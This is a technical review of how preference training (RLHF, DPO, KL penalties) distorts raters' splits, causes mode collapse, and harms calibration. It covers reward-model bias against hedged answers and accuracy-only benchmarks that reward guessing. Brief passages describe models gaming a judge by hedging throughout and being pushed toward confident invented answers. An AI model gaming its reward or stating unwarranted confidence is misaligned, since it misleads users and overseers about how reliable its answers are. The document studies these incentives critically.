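When nobody can check which answer is correct, developers rely on preference training, but raters often disagree. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, one reasonable goal is for the model to answer A 60% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this *preference matching* and show that standard preference training does not achieve it even with a perfect reward model.

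The reward model can learn the split. The usual Bradley–Terry assumption sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, A's reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher. The distortion comes from the next stage, which trains the language model on these rewards.

### What the KL penalty does to a 60/40 split

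The penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, the reference model, is β times the KL divergence of the trained model's distribution p from the reference model's distribution p_ref. The optimum of the average reward minus this penalty follows in four steps:

1. Written out, the objective is the average of r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the model's sampled responses y.
2. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the quantity being averaged is β ln(p_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/p(y)).
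3. Let Z be the sum of p_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let p\*(y) be p_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p\*.
4. Z doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p\*.

The best model therefore gives each response a probability proportional to p_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β). DPO has the same optimum. With two answers, the best model's odds of answering A are the reference model's odds times (the raters' odds of preferring A)^(1/β). The table shows how often the best model answers A when 60% of raters prefer it.

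| How often the reference model answers A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |

Only the top left cell matches the raters' split. A small β exaggerates the majority. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A lopsided reference model also distorts the split and can reverse it. If the reference model rarely gives A, the trained model answers A only 14% of the time at β = 1, although most raters prefer A.

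*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model turns an 80/20 split among raters into 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 0.01, it turns even a 51/49 split into 98/2. This effect is large enough to explain overconfidence like that measured by Nakkiran and colleagues after DPO, although a real training run may stop well short of the optimum.

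Xiao and colleagues use *preference collapse* to mean the extreme case in which the model almost ignores the minority's preference. It can result from a small β or from a reference model that gives one response nearly all the probability. To see how often reference models do this, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta, and computed each response's share of the pair's total probability. The reference models' shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' shares were spread more evenly.

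Response length may explain much of this. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response of 30 tokens is about a thousand times less probable than one of 20 tokens. Two texts can therefore have very unequal probabilities even if the model expresses their meanings equally often. The finding shows that the reference model strongly favors some texts, but not that it favors some answers over others.

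The formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where it can't, with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose one available model always gives the same valid response and has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the reference. Another gives varied responses, 10% of them invalid, and has a divergence of 1. At β = 0.1, the varied model scores 0.80 and the repetitive one 0.31. At β = 0.01, they score 0.89 and 0.93, so training favors the repetitive model. A small β can thus cause collapse even when the ideal distribution is varied.

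### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term R(p(y)) that, when added to the reward, makes the best model match the raters. For a fixed prompt, the objective is the sum of p(r + R(p)) over all responses. At the optimum, its slope must be the same for every response, so r + R(p) + pR′(p) is a constant. Matching requires p to be proportional to e^r, which means that r is ln p plus a constant. Substituting this gives

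R(p) + pR′(p) = −ln p + constant.

The left side is the derivative of pR(p). Integrating and dividing by p gives R(p) = −ln p + C₁ + C₂/p. Neither constant affects the optimum, because C₁ adds the same amount to every response and C₂/p averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. The remaining term, −ln p, averages to the entropy of the model's responses.

The new objective is therefore the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. In the example, a model that answers A with probability x scores 0.405x plus the entropy of its answers. The slope of this score is 0.405 − ln(x/(1 − x)), which is zero at x = 0.6. The entropy bonus here determines the value of x at which training stops, whereas the bonuses in Jin and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments were about a thousandth of this size and only slowed collapse.

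The plain version fails on real text because nothing in it favors fluent language. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings. If the reward model scored every meaningless string 100 points below one good answer, the meaningless strings together would still get almost 4,000 times as much probability as that answer. The OPT model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the standard penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.15 against 5.48), but one of its responses repeated a single word hundreds of times.

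Xiao and colleagues' *conditional* version applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold. It applies the standard KL penalty, with β = 1, to the rest. The optimal model then weights a response above the threshold by e^r and one below it by p_ref(y)e^r. The relative frequencies of responses above the threshold therefore match the raters' split, while the reference model's low probabilities still suppress the others.

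The threshold can also exclude a legitimate minority answer. Suppose the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the raters split 60/40, and the threshold is 0.3. A keeps its full weight of 1.5, while B's weight falls from 1 to 0.2, so the model answers A 88% of the time. With the standard penalty and β = 1, it would answer A 86% of the time.

### What the experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of human preferences between assistant responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and compared how the language model and the reward model divide probability between them. Their measure, *preference matching divergence*, is the KL divergence between the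 two splits, averaged over prompts.

The table compares the standard penalty with the threshold that gave the lowest divergence in each setting.

| Model and β | Training | Divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| | Conditional | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.53 | 131 | 5.48 | 0.92 |
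| | Conditional | 1.33 | 256 | 6.17 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | Standard | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| | Conditional | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| | Conditional | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

Divergence fell in every setting, and the paper's headline improvements are 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The remaining mismatch is large. Even the best result in the table has a divergence of about 0.69 (ln 2), which is what a model would get if it put nearly all of a pair's probability on one response while the reward model split it evenly.

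The 41% improvement is also for β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before using it as the target, reasoning that a reward model fits its training data imperfectly and that β can correct the reward's scale. But if the reward model has correctly learned a 60/40 split, dividing by 0.1 makes the target 98/2, the exaggeration the method is supposed to remove. At β = 1, OPT's improvement was 24%.

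Response length also complicates the comparison. The conditional versions produced responses about twice as long, averaging so close to 256 tokens that most probably hit a length limit. Two responses of equal length have more similar probabilities than two of different lengths, so part of the lower divergence may come from the responses being closer in length.

Entropy fell, although the method adds an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold steers the model towards responses that were already probable. The figures seem to be averages per token, so the total entropy of a longer response may still have risen. Neither figure measures how often sampled responses to one prompt differ in meaning, and they did not group the samples by answer. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method fits the reward model's scores better, but they do not show whether a 60/40 split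 among raters produces a 60/40 split among sampled answers.

### Separate weights for entropy and for the reference model

The KL penalty rewards both entropy and responses that are probable under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately in Soft Preference Learning. If the weight on entropy is w and the weight on the reference model is β, the odds of answering A are the reference odds to the power β/w multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/w. Setting w = β gives standard training.

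With w = 1 and β = 0.1, if the reference model gives A 90% of the time and raters favor A 60 to 40, the trained model gives A 65% of the time, compared with 99.8% after standard training at the same β. The weakness is that the reference model also keeps text fluent, and this objective reduces its influence. If two texts have equal rewards and one is a million times less probable than the other under the reference model, it is only four times less probable after training.

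Slocum and colleagues tested the method with DPO-style training on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In open-ended conversation, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured variety and quality. Their method gave a better tradeoff between the two than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine combinations of measures. Raising the temperature acts on each token separately and soon produces non-words, while the entropy weight flattens the distribution over whole responses.

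On two multiple-choice sets, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model less calibrated than it had been before preference training. Calibration was measured using the probabilities of the answer letters. Increasing the entropy weight brought calibration error below that starting level, while accuracy stayed about the same as with DPO.

An entropy weight between β and 1 gave the best results, better than full matching. Slocum and colleagues think noise in the ratings may be one reason. Raters of the conversation dataset disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If raters choose the worse response by mistake 20% of the time, a model that matches them will give it just as often, while favoring the majority removes such mistakes.

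*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. If the training program treats that probability as a constant, the average update follows the gradient of Σ r ln p, a sum that is highest when each outcome's frequency is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 then lead to frequencies of 60% and 40%. The KL penalty is needed only to keep the model close to the reference, not to prevent collapse.

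### Splits that comparisons can't reveal

With two answers, pairwise comparisons give the share of raters who prefer each one. With three or more, they may not determine how many raters like each answer best. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is then a tie. The comparisons would also all be ties if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Preference matching gives each answer a third of the samples in both cases, even though B is nobody's first choice in the first case and half the raters' first choice in the second.

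Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can always recover the first-choice shares. Their method works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and chooses a distribution that guarantees each answer a minimum proportion of its true share.

A single reward per answer can also fit the comparisons badly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, then green, then blue, while three rank blue first, then red, then green. The reward model ranks red highest, although three of the five like blue best. If Bradley–Terry rewards were fitted to these preferences, with every pair compared equally often, sampling each answer in proportion to its exponentiated reward would produce red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. In the group, 40% like red best,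 60% like blue best and nobody likes green best.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who include some of the researchers behind preference matching, consider in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* whether training could do without the reward model. They study an alternative called Nash learning, which trains the model toward a distribution of responses that no other distribution beats in head-to-head comparisons. They prove that no smooth, learnable way of scoring these comparisons can guarantee an exact match to the raters' split, even if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. They also cite a result that this assumption almost never holds for randomly generated preferences.

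Paraphrases can also distort answer frequencies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ranking rules like the one implicit in reward models are vulnerable to clones, meaning that adding similar options can change the winner. Preference matching has a similar problem because it sets the frequency of each text rather than each answer. If A has three equally good wordings, B has one, and raters prefer each wording of A to B by 60 to 40, the odds of A are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the model answers A 82% of the time. Matching the raters' split over answers would require grouping responses by meaning during training, as CSR does.

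### When a split among raters is a chance of being right

On a matter of taste, a user would want to know how the raters split. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If 80% of customers would prefer the meat dish, a model that recommends it in 80% of samples shows how divided the customers are. The claim "the next customer will prefer the meat dish" is also true 80% of the time, so if the raters resemble the customers, the share of raters who prefer the meat dish equals the chance that the claim is right.

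Matching the split among raters can also give calibrated forecasts, but only if the raters disagree in the right proportion. Suppose the raters are forecasters who each use a different weather model, and 70% of them predict rain on days when the chance of rain is 70%. A language model that matches this split is calibrated. If instead every forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, they will all prefer the answer "rain" to "no rain", and a language model that matches their 100/0 split will be overconfident.

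On questions of fact, either the majority or the minority of raters can be wrong. Suppose 80% of raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, which is false. A model that matches them gives the false answer in 80% of its samples. If 80% of raters choose the right answer to another question and 20% choose the wrong one, the model's samples have the same semantic entropy for both questions, 0.50, even though the most common answer is wrong for the first and right for the second.

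When raters make independent mistakes, the majority answer is much more likely to be right than the share of raters who chose it suggests. If each of 11 raters has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the raters do is then underconfident in its most common answer. When raters share a misconception, the model is overconfident. For its samples to be calibrated, the majority would have to be right on 80% of the questions that split raters 80/20, and preference training does not ensure this. Raters also respond to qualities other than correctness, including confident wording.

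Many questions mix fact and opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They suggest that a model should reflect this range of views. A user who asked such a model the question many times would get the minimum wage answer about 55% of the time. That would show how popular the answer is, but the user could easily mistake it for a 55% chance that a higher minimum wage would work best.

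Slocum and colleagues call their method a proper scoring rule when the entropy weight is 1, but it scores the model against raters' preferences. Their better results on TruthfulQA and MMLU therefore don't show that the share of raters who prefer an answer equals its chance of being right. A simpler explanation is that DPO had made the model overconfident almost everywhere, and a higher entropy weight flattened its probabilities.

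Xiao and colleagues similarly call for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion. But their objective treats all prompts alike, and one of their examples of a failed response is about why birds migrate, which is a factual question. To respect their stated limit, a developer would have to separate questions of opinion from questions of fact before training and reward correctness on the factual ones.

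## Whether rewarding spread conflicts with rewarding one confident answer

A preference reward pushes a model's samples towards one answer, while a proper scoring rule pushes them towards the true odds. If a developer applies both to the same samples, the model can't fully optimize for both. The size of the conflict depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what raters and benchmarks reward.

### The accuracy cost of a single draw

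In the 70/30 class, a single answer sampled from a calibrated model is right 58% of the time, against 70% for always answering A. This 12-point gap is close to the largest possible for questions with two possible answers. If the better answer is right with probability b, the gap is (2b − 1)(1 − b). It peaks at 12.5 points when b is 0.75, and falls to 8 points at 0.9 and 1 point at 0.99.

The accuracy gap between a calibrated draw and the most probable answer can be larger when there are many possible answers. If one answer has a 50% chance of being right and the remaining probability is spread thinly over hundreds of others, a calibrated draw is right only about 25% of the time. However many answers there are, a calibrated draw is never wrong more than twice as often as the most probable answer.

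Trained models show similar losses in accuracy, although other causes contribute. CSR was almost four points less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA, and MaD-RL lost between one and nine points.

The loss in accuracy applies to users who look at one answer. If a user draws two answers and can recognize a right one, as a programmer can by running tests, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − [0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x²], where x is the probability that the model answers A. The part in brackets is the expected Brier penalty, so the user succeeds most often, 79% of the time, when x is 0.7. With x = 1, the second draw adds nothing and the user succeeds 70% of the time. For questions with two possible answers, the calibrated model is therefore the best one for this user. With three draws, the best x drops to 0.60.

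### Adding a preference reward to the Brier score

A constructed example shows how quickly a preference for one answer removes the spread. The arithmetic is an illustration and doesn't come from any published experiment. Take the negative of the Brier penalty as the reward, and add a preference reward of weight w each time the model answers A. The expected reward is

−(x − 0.7)² − 0.21 + wx.

The objective's slope is −2(x − 0.7) + w, where x is the probability that the model answers A. The optimum is therefore x = 0.7 + w/2, so the model answers A every time once w reaches 0.6. With the log score instead of the Brier score, the optimum rises more slowly with w and never reaches 1.

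| Weight on the preference reward | Best x, Brier score | Accuracy of one draw | Best x, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 62% | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 66% | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.95 |

A weight of 0.6 is small by the standards of preference training. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, if 65% of raters prefer A to B, A's reward is 0.62 higher than B's. A developer who added that reward to the Brier score without scaling it down would get a collapsed model, even though 35% of the raters preferred B.

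More generally, if the favored answer is right with probability b, the best x is b + w/2, up to a maximum of 1. At w = 0.4, a question with b = 0.55 gets x = 0.75 and one with b = 0.7 gets x = 0.9. The two stay in order, and a developer could correct the overconfidence by subtracting 0.2. But every question with b of 0.8 or above gets x = 1, and no correction can separate them. A preference reward therefore removes discrimination first among the questions the model is most likely to get right.

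The example also assumes that raters prefer A, the answer that is more often right. If they prefer B, the optimal probability of answering A is 0.7 − w/2. At w = 0.4 the model answers A only half the time, and at w = 1.4 it always answers B, which is wrong 70% of the time.

### Raters and reward models penalize expressed doubt

Preferences also affect how confident an answer sounds. The main early evidence for this is *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used RewardBench, a test set of response pairs in which one is known to be better. The researchers made two copies of each response and attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. Both models they describe in detail, a reward model for PPO and a DPO-trained model that can serve as a reward model, consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence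 copy, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

Language models trained on such rewards show the expected result. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA. The models used a range of scores before preference training but gave mostly high scores afterward. Ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but increased ECE and lowered AUROC.

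Reward models still had this bias against hedged answers in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to knowledge and mathematics questions. All five significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

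These two results together mean that hedging never raises the expected score. Fein and colleagues propose scoring a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Suppose the four scores are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Hedging then lowers the score by 0.2 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.4 when the answer is wrong, so it raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. If hedging also lowers the score of a wrong answer, a model that maximizes the reward should never hedge, however uncertain it is.

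The repair takes little compute. It averages the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracts the average over direct answers, and removes the resulting direction before the model computes a score. Afterwards, each of the five models scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The reward for hedging therefore depends on which questions the reward model gets right, and the language model may get different ones right.

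The bias seems to start with human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model favored plain statements, with an average score of 4.03, over statements with an added expression of certainty (0.82) or doubt (−1.86). Human raters showed no preference for expressions of certainty but tended to reject expressions of doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hosking and colleagues in which raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, so part of the preference may come from errors they missed.

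Some developers penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and scores the claims in each description. Because a model could game the judge by hedging throughout, the reward shrinks by about 10% for each hedging phrase beyond an allowance that grows with length. The concern is reasonable, since hedging on everything doesn't show readers which claims to doubt. But the penalty counts phrases such as "possibly" whether or not the doubt was warranted. A proper score would also discourage indiscriminate hedging, while still rewarding hedges on claims that turn out to be wrong.

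Users can learn little from wording alone about whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question was missing information, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27 of 471 answers.

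### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Benchmarks add a separate incentive to give one confident answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who asked three times could tell from the disagreement that the model didn't know, but a user who asked once got a specific and plausible date.

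They blame right-or-wrong grading for the persistence of such answers. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that signals uncertainty correctly and never makes things up. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts wouldn't help much as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited evaluations that grade this way, including GPQA, MATH, SWE-bench and HLE.

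The usual remedy, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, is to subtract points for wrong answers, so that declining is the better choice below some threshold of confidence. This can stop a model from guessing, but it doesn't restore spread. In the 70/30 class, the best policy always answers A if the threshold is below 0.7 and always declines if it is above 0.7, so every sample is the same either way.

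Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs, such as invented statements, or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (collapse). This result concerns the variety of valid text rather than confidence in a particular answer.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, repeated its main point in *Why language models hallucinate*, which compares accuracy-only grading to a multiple-choice test where a wild guess might be right and a blank certainly scores zero. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai et al. propose that evaluations state how they penalize errors, which tests whether a model declines more often when the penalty is higher. They also propose that existing benchmarks adopt this format, because tests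 devoted to hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but such a ranking alone doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

These statements concern evaluation, and laboratories have said much less about rewarding calibration in training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included calibration and the effect of RLHF on it, but later reports dropped it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration rather than a complete survey. A laboratory that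 doesn't report calibration may still consider it in training, but it has one less reason to protect it.

### The case against matching a distribution

In contrast to the arguments so far, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that losing spread isn't a problem for most purposes. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct written solutions, but a user needs only one. A model can win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad without reproducing how often human experts choose each method, wording or punctuation mark.

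They also show that matching an expert's answer frequencies can be harder than answering correctly. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to each one is correct. A model then needs no training to answer correctly. But no number of examples would let it match how often a particular expert gives each answer, because the expert may choose differently on every question the model hasn't seen.

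Maximizing the probability of the training examples, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does, can fail even at the easier task of answering correctly. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules, one under which only 0 is correct and one under which both are. If the first rule is true, every example shows 0. Both rules fit those examples, so a model that reproduces them perfectly may still answer 1 on new questions.

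The alternative proposed by Joshi and colleagues learns which answers are correct instead of how often the expert gives each one. It keeps a list of candidate rules with weights and works through the examples one at a time:

1. It gives the answer that has the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rules under which that answer is correct.
2. It then sees the expert's answer and discards every rule under which that answer is wrong.
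3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule under which its own answer was wrong.

With 1,024 candidate rules, this method makes at most ten mistakes, however many correct answers each question has. If it may give k answers and only one needs to be right, the limit falls, reaching five when k is three.

That last result describes a legitimate use for several answers, but that use doesn't require calibrated sampling. In the 70/30 class, a model that gives A and then B always includes the right answer, whereas two independent draws from the calibrated model include it 79% of the time.

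The argument is strong against copying the frequencies of texts. It is weaker against calibration, which doesn't depend on wording and, in the form that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, requires only that the frequency of the most common answer equal its chance of being right. The argument also assumes that only the quality of the answer matters, but a user may want to know when to distrust it. Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer, loses 3 by acting on a wrong one and can choose not to act. For half the questions the best answer is right 70% of the time, and for the other half it is right 99% of the time. A user who can't tell the two halves apart does best to act every time, for an average of 0.38. A user who can tell them apart acts only on the second half and averages 0.48, with exactly the same answers. The gain comes from knowing the model's confidence, so samples don't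 need to disagree if the model can convey its confidence in another way.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some objectives directly reward removing spread in a model's answers. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study training that depends only on final answers, not on the reasoning behind them. To avoid summing over every chain of thought that leads to an answer, they recast the problem as a game between the language model and a target distribution over answers. One step computes the best target from a group of sampled answers, and the next trains the model, rewarding each answer with the logarithm of its probability under the target. They prove that the solution of the game also solves the original problem.

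The objective depends on the target. A target that favors consistency is based on the idea that a model should give the same distribution of answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it. This alone doesn't require the model to collapse to one answer. If the model splits 70/30 between A and B on the original wording and 50/50 on the paraphrase, the average of the two is 60/40. The geometric mean, which is the exact solution under the main measure of distance, is almost the same.

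Coherence-GRPO, the algorithm Mohri and colleagues use in practice, samples answers to the question and its paraphrase, pools them, and gives each response a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The target in the example becomes 100/0. They chose this because they want a sharp target for questions with one right answer, and they acknowledge that it discards the finer probability information. The algorithm uses no reference answers, so a response that matches the most common answer earns the full reward even if that answer is wrong.

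The training experiments used three models of about 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.4% for Qwen, from 66.2% to 69.4% for Llama and from 73.7% to 81.5% for Phi-3. On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 1.1 points for Llama and was essentially unchanged for the other two.

This difference fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, the majority answer is right much more often than a single sample, so training the model to match it helps. On recalled facts, the majority answer tends to be right only about as often as it appears, so matching it improves accuracy little, and the reward mainly removes the disagreement between samples that would have revealed the uncertainty. Mohri and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results do not show how much of this information about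 uncertainty the models lost.

Their second algorithm, Pairwise-GRPO, is useful where answers have no standard form. It rewards each response for its average similarity to the others in the group. If similarity is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, this reward is the answer's frequency, p(a). The reward c(a) − p(a), where c(a) is the 0/1 reward, trains a calibrated model. Adding p(a) cancels the term that produces calibration, and the model collapses to one answer. In the 70/30 class, even adding 0.6 × p(a) causes complete collapse.

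The same framework also yields a reward for variety, 1 − p(a). Adding the 0/1 reward to it gives 1 + c(a) − p(a), which is the Brier reward plus a constant. An equal mixture of correctness and this kind of variety is therefore calibrated. More weight on correctness makes the model too concentrated, and more weight on variety makes it too spread out. The other variety reward they discuss, −ln p(a), doesn't have this property. An equal mixture of it and the 0/1 reward would have the model answer A 60% of the time.

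Using −ln p(a) as the reward has another drawback, which is that the logarithm of a frequency from a small group of samples is a biased estimate. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, estimate the bias in the logarithm as about −(1 − q)/(2Kq) for an answer with probability q and a group of K samples. With 16 samples, this is −0.03 when q is 0.5 and −0.59 when q is 0.05. They argue that this bias penalizes rare answers and speeds up collapse. The formula averages over all groups, including those in which the answer never appears, so it is only a rough guide to the reward for an answer that the model did sample. They also prove that rewards that are polynomials in the frequency have exact unbiased estimators. This includes the Brier reward, which is linear in p(a).

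### Four ways to combine the goals

**Show the most frequent of several samples.** The developer trains the model for calibration and the system draws several answers, shows the user the most common one and reports its share as the confidence. The user then gets both the best answer and the uncertainty, but recovering the lost accuracy takes many samples. In the 70/30 class:

| Samples drawn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 25 |
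|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 58.0% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

Voting over three samples triples the compute and closes less than a third of the gap. The samples must also be grouped by meaning, and a long essay or a conversation may have no most common answer. Voting doesn't always replace training, either. In tests by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, the smaller model was slightly more accurate with a single response after RLVR than with a vote over 256 samples before RLVR. For the larger model, the vote was far more accurate.

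RLCR's reward is highest when the model gives the most probable answer with an accurate confidence, so the two goals don't conflict here, and the user needs only one response. However, training requires questions with checkable answers, and the resulting calibration is worse on unfamiliar questions.

A preference reward can still cause a conflict, because it may favor high stated confidence, which moves the bias from the sampled answers to the stated number. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, the model receives an average penalty of (q − p)² for stating confidence q, and the reward model adds wq. The reward is then highest at q = p + w/2, the same formula as for the samples. At w = 0.6, the best stated confidence for an answer that is right 70% of the time is 100%.

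Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. Compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered the expected calibration error of Llama3-8B on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. PPO-C removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the response, then adds 2(r − m)(s − 0.5) to the score r, where m is a running average of scores and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy.

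Neither repair needs known correct answers, but neither is a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C bonus is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy states full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and none otherwise. The reward model can also give a wrong answer a high score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives general conditions under which a reward that varies with stated confidence encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes a range of such rewards, from ones that favor underconfidence to ones that favor overconfidence, so a developer could choose which error to risk.

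One version rewards spread only among correct answers, giving a right answer a reward of 1 − p(a) and a wrong answer nothing. This is Li and colleagues' rule with correctness as the measure of quality. In the 70/30 class, if the model gives A with probability x, the average reward is 0.7(1 − x) for A and 0.3x for B. These are equal at x = 0.7, so the optimum is calibrated. If three answers are right 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the model would give them with frequencies of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, which is only slightly overconfident. Unlike under CSR, the model has no incentive to invent unusual wrong answers, because they get no reward.

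The reward has two weaknesses. First, when an answer is certainly right, its reward shrinks as it becomes more common. At x = 0.9 the push towards it is ten times weaker than under a 0/1 reward, so learning is slowest on questions the model has almost mastered. Adding an ordinary 0/1 reward speeds this up, but the 70/30 class then collapses unless the spread reward has more than 4/3 of the 0/1 reward's weight. Second, the reward produces spread on questions with many right answers even when the model is sure of them, as does a target that gives equal shares to all correct answers.

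A developer could train the model to give its best answer by default and, when given a special instruction, to sample answers in proportion to the probability it assigns them. Preference rewards would apply only to ordinary prompts, and a proper scoring rule only to prompts with the instruction. Two experiments partially suggest that this is feasible. Leng and colleagues requested a confidence score in only a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, and the models kept their ability in open-ended conversation. Arabi and colleagues trained a model to sample from distributions described in the prompt, and its score on general knowledge barely changed. However, neither experiment trained a model to sample from its own beliefs about facts while preference training made its ordinary answers less varied.

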